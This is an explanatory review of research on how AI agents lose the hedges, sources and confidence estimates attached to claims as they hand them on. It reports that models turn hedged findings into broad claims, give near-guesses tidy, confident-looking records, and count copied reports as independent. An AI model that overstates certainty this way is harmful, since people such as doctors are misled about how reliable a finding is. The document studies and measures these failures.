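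Agreement with a claim doesn't seem to explain why models strengthen it. Belem and colleagues asked each model whether it believed the science findings and compared the answers with the shifts in its rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, close to none. On this evidence, the writer's "Drug X lowers relapse" does not show that the model thinks the drug works.

### Claims that grow without losing a hedge

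If an agent shortens "In a trial of 60 patients, drug X lowered relapse" to "Drug X lowers relapse", the claim now applies to everyone with the illness rather than to 60 patients, even though the original had no "may" or "suggests" to remove. Linguists call such unquantified statements about a whole category generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and note that language models often use generics in summaries.

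*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models on almost 5,000 summaries, looking for conclusions broader than those in the original papers. The models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, that odds ratio would mean about 35% of the models' summaries did, which is 3.5 times as likely rather than nearly five. As PsyPost points out, the human summaries came from experts, so people writing for the general public might overgeneralise more. Also, most of the summarised research was medical.

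In early 2025, newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. Models have changed several times since, but this fits with the finding that larger models haven't consistently reduced certainty distortion.

### Asking a model to preserve certainty

A prompt can include a reminder like the on-screen one that worked for people. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science tasks, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

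The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so the upward bias remained. Only the third removed it, with about 19 of 100 paraphrases sounding more certain than the source and 21 less certain. These errors cancelled out on average, but a doctor reading one sentence about one drug could still be misled about how certain the finding was.

This is probably because a general instruction changes the model's overall tendency without making it check each sentence. The model can become more cautious everywhere, which corrects some overstatements but also weakens some claims that were fine. To preserve a particular sentence's level of certainty, it would have to compare its rewrite with the source and correct any difference.

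The test may also have been unnecessarily hard, because the paraphrasing prompt told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to replace even well-chosen hedges. This can't be the whole explanation, since the news prompt had no such rule and produced a similar rate. But an agent at a handoff is usually free to copy, which is the safest choice for a carefully worded finding.

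In an account of their study for Stuff (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee warn that general requests for accuracy can even backfire. Belem and colleagues found no such effect from their instruction not to hallucinate. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so each result may be right for its own setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest reducing overgeneralisation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. But in tests by Belem and colleagues, setting it to zero increased certainty distortion by 9–20%, mostly by making rewrites more certain. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect the scope of a claim should therefore check whether rewrites keep its hedges.

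Belem and colleagues suggest stronger remedies that they haven't tested, such as showing the model examples of good rewrites, training it on them, or having a checker reject any rewrite that changes the certainty. In a chain of agents, the checker would need the original sentence, which the system could keep in a separate field. A checker that compared each version only with the previous one might treat "could be" and "may be present" as equally certain and accept the change. It would then compare "are present" with the already weakened hedge, and after that it would have no hedge left to compare with.

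## Does a confidence estimate survive a handoff?

An agent could send its confidence as a number in a separate field, so that rewording the text wouldn't remove it. If a later agent dropped the hedges from "Drug X may lower relapse", the doctor could still see from a confidence of 0.6 that the claim was uncertain. But the first agent has to measure its confidence, and the next agent has to know what the number refers to.

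### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest confidence estimates use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers almost always score lower, so some methods take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is about 0.71 here. Both numbers depend partly on wording. Even when a model gives a claim about drug X a high probability overall, it may split that probability between "lowers relapse" and "reduces relapse", which mean the same thing.

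Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely they are spread:

```
H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
```

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers say that drug X lowers relapse, H is 0. If seven say so, two say it makes no difference and one says it raises relapse, H is 0.80. A model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0, so agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

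A third method is to ask the model how confident it is. The fourth uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states (the numbers it computes while generating each token) and predicts how uncertain the model is or whether its answer is wrong.

| Method | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | The probabilities, which some providers don't return |
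| Agreement among samples | Several more answers, often 10 or 20 | Text only |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only |
| Probe | Little, once trained | Internal states, plus labelled examples for training |

Sampling is especially compute-intensive for agents, because each sample may require a new series of searches. A probe takes little compute, but it works only if the developer can download the model's weights or the provider exposes the model's internal states.

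Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*LProp*, 2026) compared several of these methods before building their own system for passing uncertainty between agents. They measured how well each method separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, semantic entropy with ten samples scored 0.75 for the small model Qwen3 8B. Token probabilities from a single answer scored between 0.69 and 0.71, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.69. Their own estimator, trained directly on which answers were wrong, scored 0.81, but its 512 training questions came from the same dataset, so it might do less well on unfamiliar questions. They did not include stated confidence in the comparison.

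### What a model means by "likely"

A hedge could also work as a confidence estimate if each model used its hedges consistently. If a model always wrote "likely" when it was about 70% confident, the next agent could learn to read it that way, even if people use the word differently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They sampled further answers to each question and defined the model's confidence in a sentence as the share of those answers that did not contradict it. They defined the value of a hedge as the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, and also gave a value to sentences with no hedge.

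Within a dataset, the values predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one dataset to another, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A receiving agent that learned what "likely" means from questions about history could therefore misread it in a note about a clinical trial.

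For most models, a hedge that signalled high confidence in one dataset also tended to do so in others, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between sentences with a hedge and those without. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed the same for one small model, Qwen3 1.7B. The presence of a hedge is thus a fairly reliable sign of doubt, but the choice of hedge adds little information.

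The values of different hedges were also close together, and Liu and Cohan conclude that models have trouble distinguishing levels of confidence expressed in words. They argue that a narrow range of confidence can't explain this, since confidence in most tasks ran from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, because a few extreme sentences can produce a full range even if nearly all the others are close to 0.9.

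Liu and Cohan tried telling four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, but the values moved even closer together. The experiments mostly used questions with short answers and allowed one hedge per sentence, so the results could differ for notes passed between agents.

### What the receiver cannot see

If the sender's confidence doesn't arrive, the receiver could try to estimate its own. *Lost in Communication* tested whether this works when an orchestrator relays a subagent's reply. It applied four standard estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The tasks involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. *Lost in Communication* calls this loss "vanishing uncertainty".

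The likely reason is that relaying a sentence is much easier than finding out whether it is true. The orchestrator only needs to repeat the subagent's reply from its context window. Over ten attempts, it will probably write nearly the same sentence each time, with high token probabilities, whether the subagent was certain or guessing. Its confidence then mostly reflects how easy the copying was. Measurement error may account for some of the weak correlation, since two noisy estimates agree less than the quantities behind them. Even so, a developer who measures only the orchestrator's confidence can't reliably tell whether the subagent was certain or guessing.

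*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives a more general reason. Before an agent calls a tool or fills in a data field, it may consider several options, but it passes on only the one it chose. Suppose the reader has to record the effect of drug X from table 2. In one copy of the paper, the column headings are clear. In another they are cut off, so the reader has to guess which column is the drug and which is the placebo. These are invented probabilities for the two cases:

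| Value of the field | Clear headings | Headings cut off |
|---|---|---|
| lower | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| higher | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| no difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The reader picks the most probable value, so both copies produce the same record:

```
{"drug": "X", "effect_on_relapse": "lower"}
```

The entropy of the options was 0.15 with clear headings and 0.78 without them, but the record contains only one option in both cases. Any rule the summariser applies to this record alone must therefore give both versions the same confidence. The tidy format may even make the near-guess from the version without headings look more trustworthy, because a complete record looks like the result of a completed check. The paper calls this confidence laundering.

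The argument applies only to a receiver that has no other evidence. If the summariser can open the same copy of paper Y, it may notice the missing headings. But it would have to repeat the reader's work, and nothing in the record indicates that this entry needs rechecking.

An alternative is to measure uncertainty at the agent doing the work and report it to the orchestrator. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an orchestrator that chooses its next step based on semantic uncertainty. It also cites a healthcare system that uses semantic entropy alone to decide when to hand over a diagnosis. Such a system would still hand over a wrong diagnosis if the model made the same mistake every time.

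*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* found that giving the receiver an uncertainty signal made it less overconfident in every model tested. The paper doesn't explain how it measured overconfidence in this comparison, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A receiver can also become less overconfident by doubting every claim, including correct ones. To show that the signal helps, an experiment would have to check whether the receiver doubts incorrect claims more than correct ones.

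### A score, a description or internal states

The signal can be a single score, a written description or a model's internal states. A score is short, and any program can compare it with a threshold, but it gives the summariser no sign that the problem lies in the column headings. A written description can explain the problem: "The value may be 'higher' instead, because the headings are cut off." It works between any two models, and people can read it, but it takes up space in the context window, and a later agent may shorten it like any other text. Internal states can hold more detail than either, but people can't read them and another model usually can't use them directly.

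*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* compares these options using Qwen 1.5B, a very small model that answered HotpotQA questions by searching the web. The model answered each question 20 times, and the semantic entropy of its answers determined whether it counted as uncertain. A second component then had to infer this from what it received:

| What the receiver gets | Score for ranking uncertain cases higher | Accuracy |
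|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a separate breakdown of 600 questions, the paper classes 79% as highly uncertain. If the test used the same threshold, a component that always answered "uncertain" would be as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the single score. The ranking score doesn't have this problem, since a component that always gives the same answer earns only 0.5.

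The comparison also shows only that one particular score carried little information, not that any single score must. Semantic entropy is itself a single number, and it defined the right answers in this test, so a handoff that included it would have scored perfectly. The test also measured only whether the receiver could tell that the sender was uncertain, not whether the receiver then gave better answers.

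*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) measured success on whole tasks. Its subagents send the orchestrator a report on their progress, uncertainty and obstacles; a request for a change of plan; and the tool results that support the report. Removing any of these lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents. Removing the tool results lowered it the most, since the orchestrator could no longer judge whether the report was reliable. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the results suggest that a statement of doubt is most useful with its evidence attached.

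### How LProp revises an inherited answer

LProp, from largely the same team as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, is a method for passing on internal states in a form the receiver can update. The sender transmits a list of candidate answers. Each has a weight (its share of the total probability) and usually 64 numbers condensed from the model's internal states when it considered that answer. The receiver gets this list and the question, but not the sender's private documents.

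When new evidence arrives, LProp adjusts the weights in two steps. In the simplest notation, wᵢ is the inherited weight of answer i and pᵢ is the weight that the new evidence alone would give it:

```
mixed weight of i = (1 − α) · wᵢ + α · pᵢ
new weight of i   = mixed weight of i · exp(ρᵢ), rescaled so that all weights add up to 1
```

α determines how much the new evidence counts, and ρᵢ raises or lowers a particular answer. Small trained networks set both, using the internal states and the evidence. For yes/no questions, α is 0 and only the second step has an effect.

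Suppose the reader sends "lower" with a weight of 0.80, "no difference" with 0.15 and "higher" with 0.05. Then a larger trial arrives whose results alone would suggest weights of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. With α = 0.5, the mixed weights are 0.50, 0.425 and 0.075. If ρ is 0.5 for "no difference" and 0 for the others, the new weights are about 0.39, 0.55 and 0.06. The answer changes to "no difference", with an uncertainty of 0.45. If the reader had sent only "lower", the receiver would have had no weights to revise.

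Shi and colleagues describe a real case from a statistics question with four options. The sender put 92% of the weight on D, which was wrong. The weight on B rose from 5% to 77% after the receiver saw a worked solution, and to 87% after a check of that solution. They picked this example afterwards because it worked.

Their main test used two open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They split the evidence for each question so that the sender saw the first part and the receiver saw the rest. The table compares LProp with the best of four rival methods in each case. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, except for HotpotQA, where partly correct answers also earn credit:

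| Questions | Qwen3 8B, best rival | Qwen3 8B, LProp | Mistral 7B, best rival | Mistral 7B, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no, one passage) | 78.7 | 83.1 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 67.5 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 89.2 | 89.5 | 46.8 | 58.9 |
| HotpotQA (open answers) | 51.3 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 40.2 |

LProp also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any rival in all eight cases. Excluding training, it processed an average of 61% fewer tokens than AUQ, a method that stores written explanations of uncertainty and has the model reconsider its answer.

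The gains are large for Mistral, but two of the gains for Qwen are too small to distinguish from chance. LProp also had an advantage because its networks learned from hundreds or thousands of similar questions. By contrast, three of the four rivals only estimate uncertainty, so Shi and colleagues had to add a step in which the model reconsidered its answer. On BoolQ with Qwen, a trained receiver of about the same size reached 81.9%, above the best rival, when it got the weights but no internal states from the sender.

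The clearest evidence for internal states comes from tests that changed only the handoff or the receiver. Shi and colleagues retrained LProp for these tests, so its scores differ slightly from those in the main comparison. All figures are percentages of fully correct answers with Qwen:

| Questions | Before new evidence | Weights only | 128-token text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.9 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
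| StrategyQA | 65.2 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HotpotQA | 47.9 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 |

Full LProp did best every time, but the text summary came within 2 percentage points, which is encouraging for developers who can't access internal states. The summary described the sender's evidence, not specifically its uncertainty. A note that listed the alternatives and the reasons for doubt might do better, but nobody has tested one under the same conditions.

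LProp can't currently replace text in most agent systems. It requires access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with models available only through an interface that returns text or token probabilities. The tests also used the same model as both sender and receiver. Because each model represents information differently, developers may have to retrain LProp's networks whenever they change the model.

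The fixed list of candidates is also a limit, because the receiver can never choose an answer that isn't on the sender's list. This doesn't matter for yes/no questions, where the list is always complete, and LProp corrected 63% of the initial errors on BoolQ, which has only such questions. On HotpotQA, which has open questions, the list came from four sampled answers plus a category for everything else, and LProp corrected only 8% of the errors. HotpotQA is also harder in other ways, so the list may not explain the whole difference. But most claims that agents exchange are more like open questions than yes/no ones. For example, a reader that never considers whether drug X works only in younger patients can't pass on a weight for that possibility.

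### How a score changes its meaning

A number can arrive intact and still mislead the receiver. Xia and colleagues describe an uncertainty signal in five parts: the signal itself, what it is about, what decision it serves, where it is available, and whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. In this example, the reader's 0.9 stays the same while everything else changes:

| Part | In the reader's note | In the orchestrator's rule |
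|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What it is about | Whether the reader copied table 2 correctly | Whether drug X lowers relapse |
| Decision it serves | Which entries a person should check first | Whether to accept the claim without a check |
| Where it is available | On the reviewer's screen | In the system's shared data |
| Whose it is, and who uses it | The reader's, used by a reviewer | The whole system's, used by the orchestrator |

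The second row shows object drift. The third row shows what Xia and colleagues call role mismatch, because the orchestrator now uses a score meant only for ranking claims to decide which ones to accept.

They call a third failure semantic drift, where a number's meaning changes when a system expresses it differently. Suppose nine of ten sampled answers agree, and the reader's software records this as 0.9, which measures only how consistently the model answered. The next program displays the number as "90% confident", and the doctor takes this as a 90% chance that the claim is true.

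More detailed signals could prevent some of these mistakes, but they are harder to pass on. A field that accepts one number cannot hold a list of alternatives or a range of probabilities. If the software reduces the list to its highest weight, the receiver loses the information the list was meant to convey. Xia and colleagues therefore want developers to specify what a signal means as part of the interface between components, instead of treating it as optional metadata.

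Methods that combine uncertainty from successive agents, such as *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), which estimates the probability of error at each step, also work only if they interpret their inputs correctly. Even correctly labelled estimates can become unreliable when agents select or combine them, and Xia and colleagues point out that there is no general theory of when calibration survives. Suppose the reader gives all forty findings a confidence of 0.9 and 36 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The summariser then keeps the ten most striking. Misread figures are often striking, so those ten could include three of the four errors. Each finding would still carry its 0.9, but only seven would be right.

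## How much do errors grow when origin and doubt are lost?

Even a small error rate adds up if no agent catches the mistakes of the one before it. Suppose five agents handle a claim in turn and each gets it wrong in 10% of cases. The claim arrives intact only if none of the five errs, so the chance that it arrives wrong is:

```
1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41
```

This calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, that no mistake cancels an earlier one, and that every agent passes on whatever it receives. Sources and hedges could change how often agents pass on mistakes, because a hedge can prompt the next agent to check a claim against its source.

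### From one agent's error to the next

*PropUQ-MAS* adds an acceptance rate to this calculation. Under its rule, an agent's output is wrong if the agent makes a mistake of its own or accepts one from a parent, meaning an agent whose output it received. Let u be the chance of a mistake of its own, r₁ the chance that a parent is wrong, and a₁ the chance that the agent accepts the parent's output when it is wrong. The agent then takes over an error from this parent with probability a₁r₁ and avoids doing so with probability 1 − a₁r₁. Its output is right only if it avoids this for every parent and makes no mistake itself, which gives its total chance of error:

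```
r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − a₁r₁) × (1 − a₂r₂) × …
```

In a simple chain, each agent has only one parent. The table shows the chance of error after each agent when u is 0.1:

| Agent | Accepts every error (a = 1) | Accepts 80% of errors | Accepts 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
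| 5 | 41.0% | 28.8% | 13.7% |

With full acceptance, the error rate keeps climbing towards 100% as the chain gets longer. With 80% acceptance, it levels off at about 36%, where the agents reject old errors as fast as they add new ones. With 30% acceptance, it has nearly stopped growing by the third agent.

The acceptance rates here are assumed. *PropUQ-MAS* did not test whether hedges and citations lower acceptance from 80% to 30%, the drop needed to cut the final error rate from 29% to 14%. The rule also leaves out the correct work that an agent rejects. An agent that rejected everything it received would have an error rate of only 10%, but it would discard all the correct work.

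### How well the rule finds errors

*PropUQ-MAS* used the rule to predict which outputs were wrong. It took u from the token probabilities or the agent's stated confidence. After each answer, it asked the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much it had relied on each incoming message, and used the rating as the acceptance rate.

One example is a school problem in which a third of 36 penguins swim away and "another one-third" go into a cave. The question is how many are left, and the expected answer is 12.

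| Agent | What it did | Own uncertainty | Reliance on previous agent | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Planned to subtract 12 twice | 0.15 | none | 0.15 |
| Critic | Suggested taking a third of the remaining 24 instead | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Refiner | Adopted the critic's version | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Solver | Answered 16 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The solver was 90% confident because it only had to carry out a simple plan. The combined figure still reflects the critic's doubt from two handoffs earlier.

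The main tests used teams of four agents, arranged in three ways, on mathematics, medical and programming questions. In 52 of 54 comparisons, the rule distinguished wrong final answers from right ones better than the agent's own uncertainty did. The median gain was only 7%, and the largest gains came where the agent's own estimate was poor. For a chain of Qwen3 8B agents answering medical questions, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the other scores stayed below 0.7.

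Most of the gain came from counting inherited uncertainty at all, rather than from knowing how much of it the agent had accepted. Setting every acceptance rate to 1 lowered the medical score only from 0.791 to 0.785. The rates that agents reported did track their behaviour, though. When an incoming answer was wrong, agents reporting the lowest acceptance rates repeated the error 5% of the time, compared with 97% for those reporting the highest. But agents reported these rates after answering, so the rates may partly reflect whether their answer matched the incoming one.

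These tests measured only ranking, so they don't show that a combined uncertainty of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and every agent saw the original question as well as the previous agent's message.

### Uncertainty of one's own and inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) made a similar split in *UProp* for a single agent working in several steps, but of entropy instead of error. A step's total uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains once all the earlier decisions are known, plus the uncertainty that comes from the different ways those decisions could have gone.

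In the earlier case, where the column headings of table 2 are cut off, the reader might write "lower" in half of its runs and "higher" in the other half. The writer copies the note faithfully, so it adds no uncertainty of its own. Across many runs, though, its answer varies as much as the reader's, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it inherited. Measuring only the writer in a single run, where the note is fixed, gives an entropy of 0.

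UProp estimates how much uncertainty each step inherits from earlier decisions by sampling ten complete runs and ten alternative decisions at each step. If the alternatives differ a lot from the decision the agent made, the next step inherits more uncertainty. Measuring this inherited uncertainty exactly would require running every possible sequence of decisions.

On tasks at a Linux command line, UProp predicted failure slightly better than the best standard method, with an average score of 0.771 against 0.748 across five models. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered the score by 4 to 7 points. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because UProp adds another inherited term for every earlier step.

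Sampling is also slow. *PropUQ-MAS* reports that on medical questions, UProp took about 11 seconds per question and scored 0.65, while the paper's own rule with token probabilities took 1.3 seconds and scored 0.84. The official UProp code was not available, so the comparison used a reimplementation, and the original might do better.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated whole

Even accurate error rates for each agent would not be enough to calculate the chain's error rate. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both. Multiplying these confidences gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and 0% if one needs heads and the other tails.

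For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is:

```
p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))
```

With success rates of 0.9, this gives 81% if the steps are independent and 85.5% if their correlation is 0.5.

The 41% figure for five agents has the same problem. If all five fail on the same hard tenth of the questions, only 10% of the answers are wrong, but if no two fail on the same question, 50% are. The 41% assumes that the agents fail independently, and a chain of real agents could fall anywhere between 10% and 50%.

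Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in single agents. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, each of the two models they tested tended to have its successes together. Multiplying the success rates therefore underestimated the agent's reliability beyond the first few steps. In chains of ordinary questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it could easily be due to chance.

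The product of an agent's stated confidences can still be too high if each one is too high. The two mistakes have opposite effects, so they may cancel out and leave a product that looks right. In these experiments, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

### Two readers of the same paper

Dependence matters even more when an orchestrator compares several reports of the same claim. Suppose paper Y is right with probability 0.8, and two agents each read it correctly with probability 0.9. Each report then has a 0.72 chance of resting on a correct source and a correct reading. An orchestrator that treats the reports as independent calculates the chance that at least one of them does:

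```
1 − (1 − 0.72)² = 0.92
```

But both reports fail if paper Y is wrong. The second reader protects only against a misreading by the first, so the correct calculation counts the paper once:

```
0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.9)²) = 0.79
```

The gap widens as readers are added. With ten readers, the first method gives more than 99.999%, while the correct figure stays just below 80%, because no number of careful readers can make the paper more reliable.

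Both calculations give the probability that at least one report has a sound basis. An orchestrator could also calculate how likely the claim is to be true, given that both reports agree. If it starts at even odds and a misreading always reverses the paper's answer, the result is 0.89 when it assumes the reports are independent and 0.79, as before, when it accounts for their shared source.

Database researchers worked out how to handle this in the 2000s. Stanford's Trio system stored data with its uncertainty and its lineage, a record of the entries each result came from, and used the lineage to calculate the result's confidence. In 2007, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced provenance semirings, a general algebra for such records that uses × for inputs a result needs together and + for alternative ways to reach it.

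If A stands for paper Y and B and C for the two readings, the first report is A × B and the second is A × C. The claim has a sound basis if either report does:

```
(A × B) + (A × C) = A × (B + C)
```

The right-hand side shows that everything depends on A. The letters have to stay until this step because replacing each report with 0.72 earlier would hide that the reports share a source. The plus means "or" here, so software can't simply add the two probabilities.

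The formula depends on accurate lineage, so it would still double-count evidence if the link between a newspaper report and paper Y were missing.

### When a shared source makes the risk look too high

Ignoring the shared source has the opposite effect under the *PropUQ-MAS* rule, which assumes that an error accepted from any parent makes the output wrong. Suppose the writer needs both reports, one for the drug's effect and the other for its side effects, and it accepts both and adds no mistakes. Treating the reports as independent gives a 1 − 0.72² = 48% chance of error. But both reports are right whenever the paper and the two readings are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the true risk is 35%.

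In the algebra, the writer's expression is A × B × C, while the expression for the orchestrator comparing two reports of one claim was A × (B + C). A developer therefore has to know how an agent uses its inputs before combining their uncertainties. A correction that always lowered confidence when sources overlap would make the writer's estimate worse.

The rule also doesn't treat agreement as evidence. In another of the team's examples, two agents gave the same wrong answer to a problem about house painters, and a third gave the right one. A summariser followed the majority. Its own uncertainty was only 0.10, but the rule raised it to 0.47. This was a useful warning, but the rule would have produced the same figure if the two agreeing agents had been right.

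### Do models notice a shared source?

Language models usually combine reports by reading them, not by applying a formula, so their behaviour has to be measured. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right with probability 0.65. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were linked, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly.

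The link between errors is 0 if reports from one source err independently and 1 if they are effectively copies. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as:

| Link between errors | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

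With full copies, Haiku counted one report almost three times. Starting from even odds, that would raise 65% confidence to about 86% without any new evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Haiku ran with reasoning off, so model size alone may not explain the difference.

Telling the model to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they erred independently. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and became less accurate in the independent case, because they discarded real evidence. The reports from the two readers of paper Y fall somewhere between copies and independent reports. Counting only one of them gives 0.72, so the second adds a little evidence, though much less than an independent trial would.

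In an agent pipeline, usually nobody tells the orchestrator how strongly two reports depend on each other, and models do worse when they have to work out what a shared source implies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation very close to the drug X example, in which two publications report the same clinical trial. In three sets of medical evidence, GPT-5.5 picked out the independent study in all ten attempts per set. When it had to combine the evidence instead, it gave too much credit to the second publication from the same trial in all five attempts per set. In later sets, an instruction to group publications by study reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model can have the right provenance in its context and still not use it.

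Repetition alone can also make a model accept a false claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false reports about invented people and could answer "true", "unsure" or "false". Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded versions. The small model phi4 went from 33% to 96% with identical copies. The effect of rewording varied by model. When the models had to choose between "true" and "false", rewording made no significant difference for phi4, and Llama 3.2 accepted the claims more often after identical copies (71%) than after reworded reports (34%). Three subagents that paraphrase the same paper produce differently worded versions, so the orchestrator can't recognize them as copies by their matching text.

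A note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story helped only some of the models. The note made Gemini Flash more sceptical of identical copies but not of reworded ones. It made no significant difference for phi4 or Llama 3.2.

Agents can also share sources other than documents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents may provide much less independent information than you would expect from three messages if they use the same model family, document collection or tool. A lineage record can include the collection and the tool, but it can't easily show that two models learned the same mistake in training. Such hidden overlap could have a large effect. In the simulations of *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a method that assumed independence quickly became less accurate as reports from one source multiplied, though the researchers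 built that dependence into the simulation.

### A belief with 220,553 citation paths

People have the same problem with scientific papers. In a 2009 BMJ study, the neurologist Steven Greenberg examined the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages them. He mapped every citation he could find between papers that discussed this belief.

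The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations. Because papers cited reviews that cited other papers, the citations formed 220,553 paths supporting the belief. Only a handful of the papers had relevant data. Authors mostly cited the ones whose data supported the belief and neglected those that weakened or contradicted it. Many of the other papers repeated the belief without adding evidence, which Greenberg called amplification. Some also cited a hypothesis as fact, much as the writer agent did with drug X.

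A reader who counted papers, or the citation paths between them, would have found overwhelming support for the belief, but those paths led back to a few experiments, not all of which agreed. The belief gained authority that the evidence didn't justify, although every citation was in print. Preserving the sources was not enough, because too few readers traced them to the data and counted each experiment once. The study covers a single belief, so it doesn't show how common such networks are.

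### When later agents reduce errors

Adding agents to a chain doesn't always increase errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer questions one after another on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the 250 three-agent runs, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines a comparison with reference facts and a judge model's verdict, so it isn't the percentage of false claims.

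Factual accuracy also fell, though only from 0.789 to 0.769. To see why, the researchers tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. Of these claims, 35% were errors that the next agent corrected, 19% were errors it weakened, about 21% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7% were errors that got worse. The agents also deleted 11% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been correct. A shorter or vaguer answer can therefore score better on hallucination while containing fewer correct facts.

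Part of the improvement came from a change of model. The average scores show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B, which had the lower hallucination score, always went third. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first. Position in the chain thus seems to account for a little over half of the original fall of 0.15.

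This result is consistent with the arithmetic of compounding because each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, not just the previous agent's answer. If the second agent deleted a correct fact, the third could still find it in the first agent's answer. The topics were also general knowledge, so each model could check claims against what it had learned in training. In terms of the five-agent calculation, these agents had good reasons to reject an error and the means to correct it.

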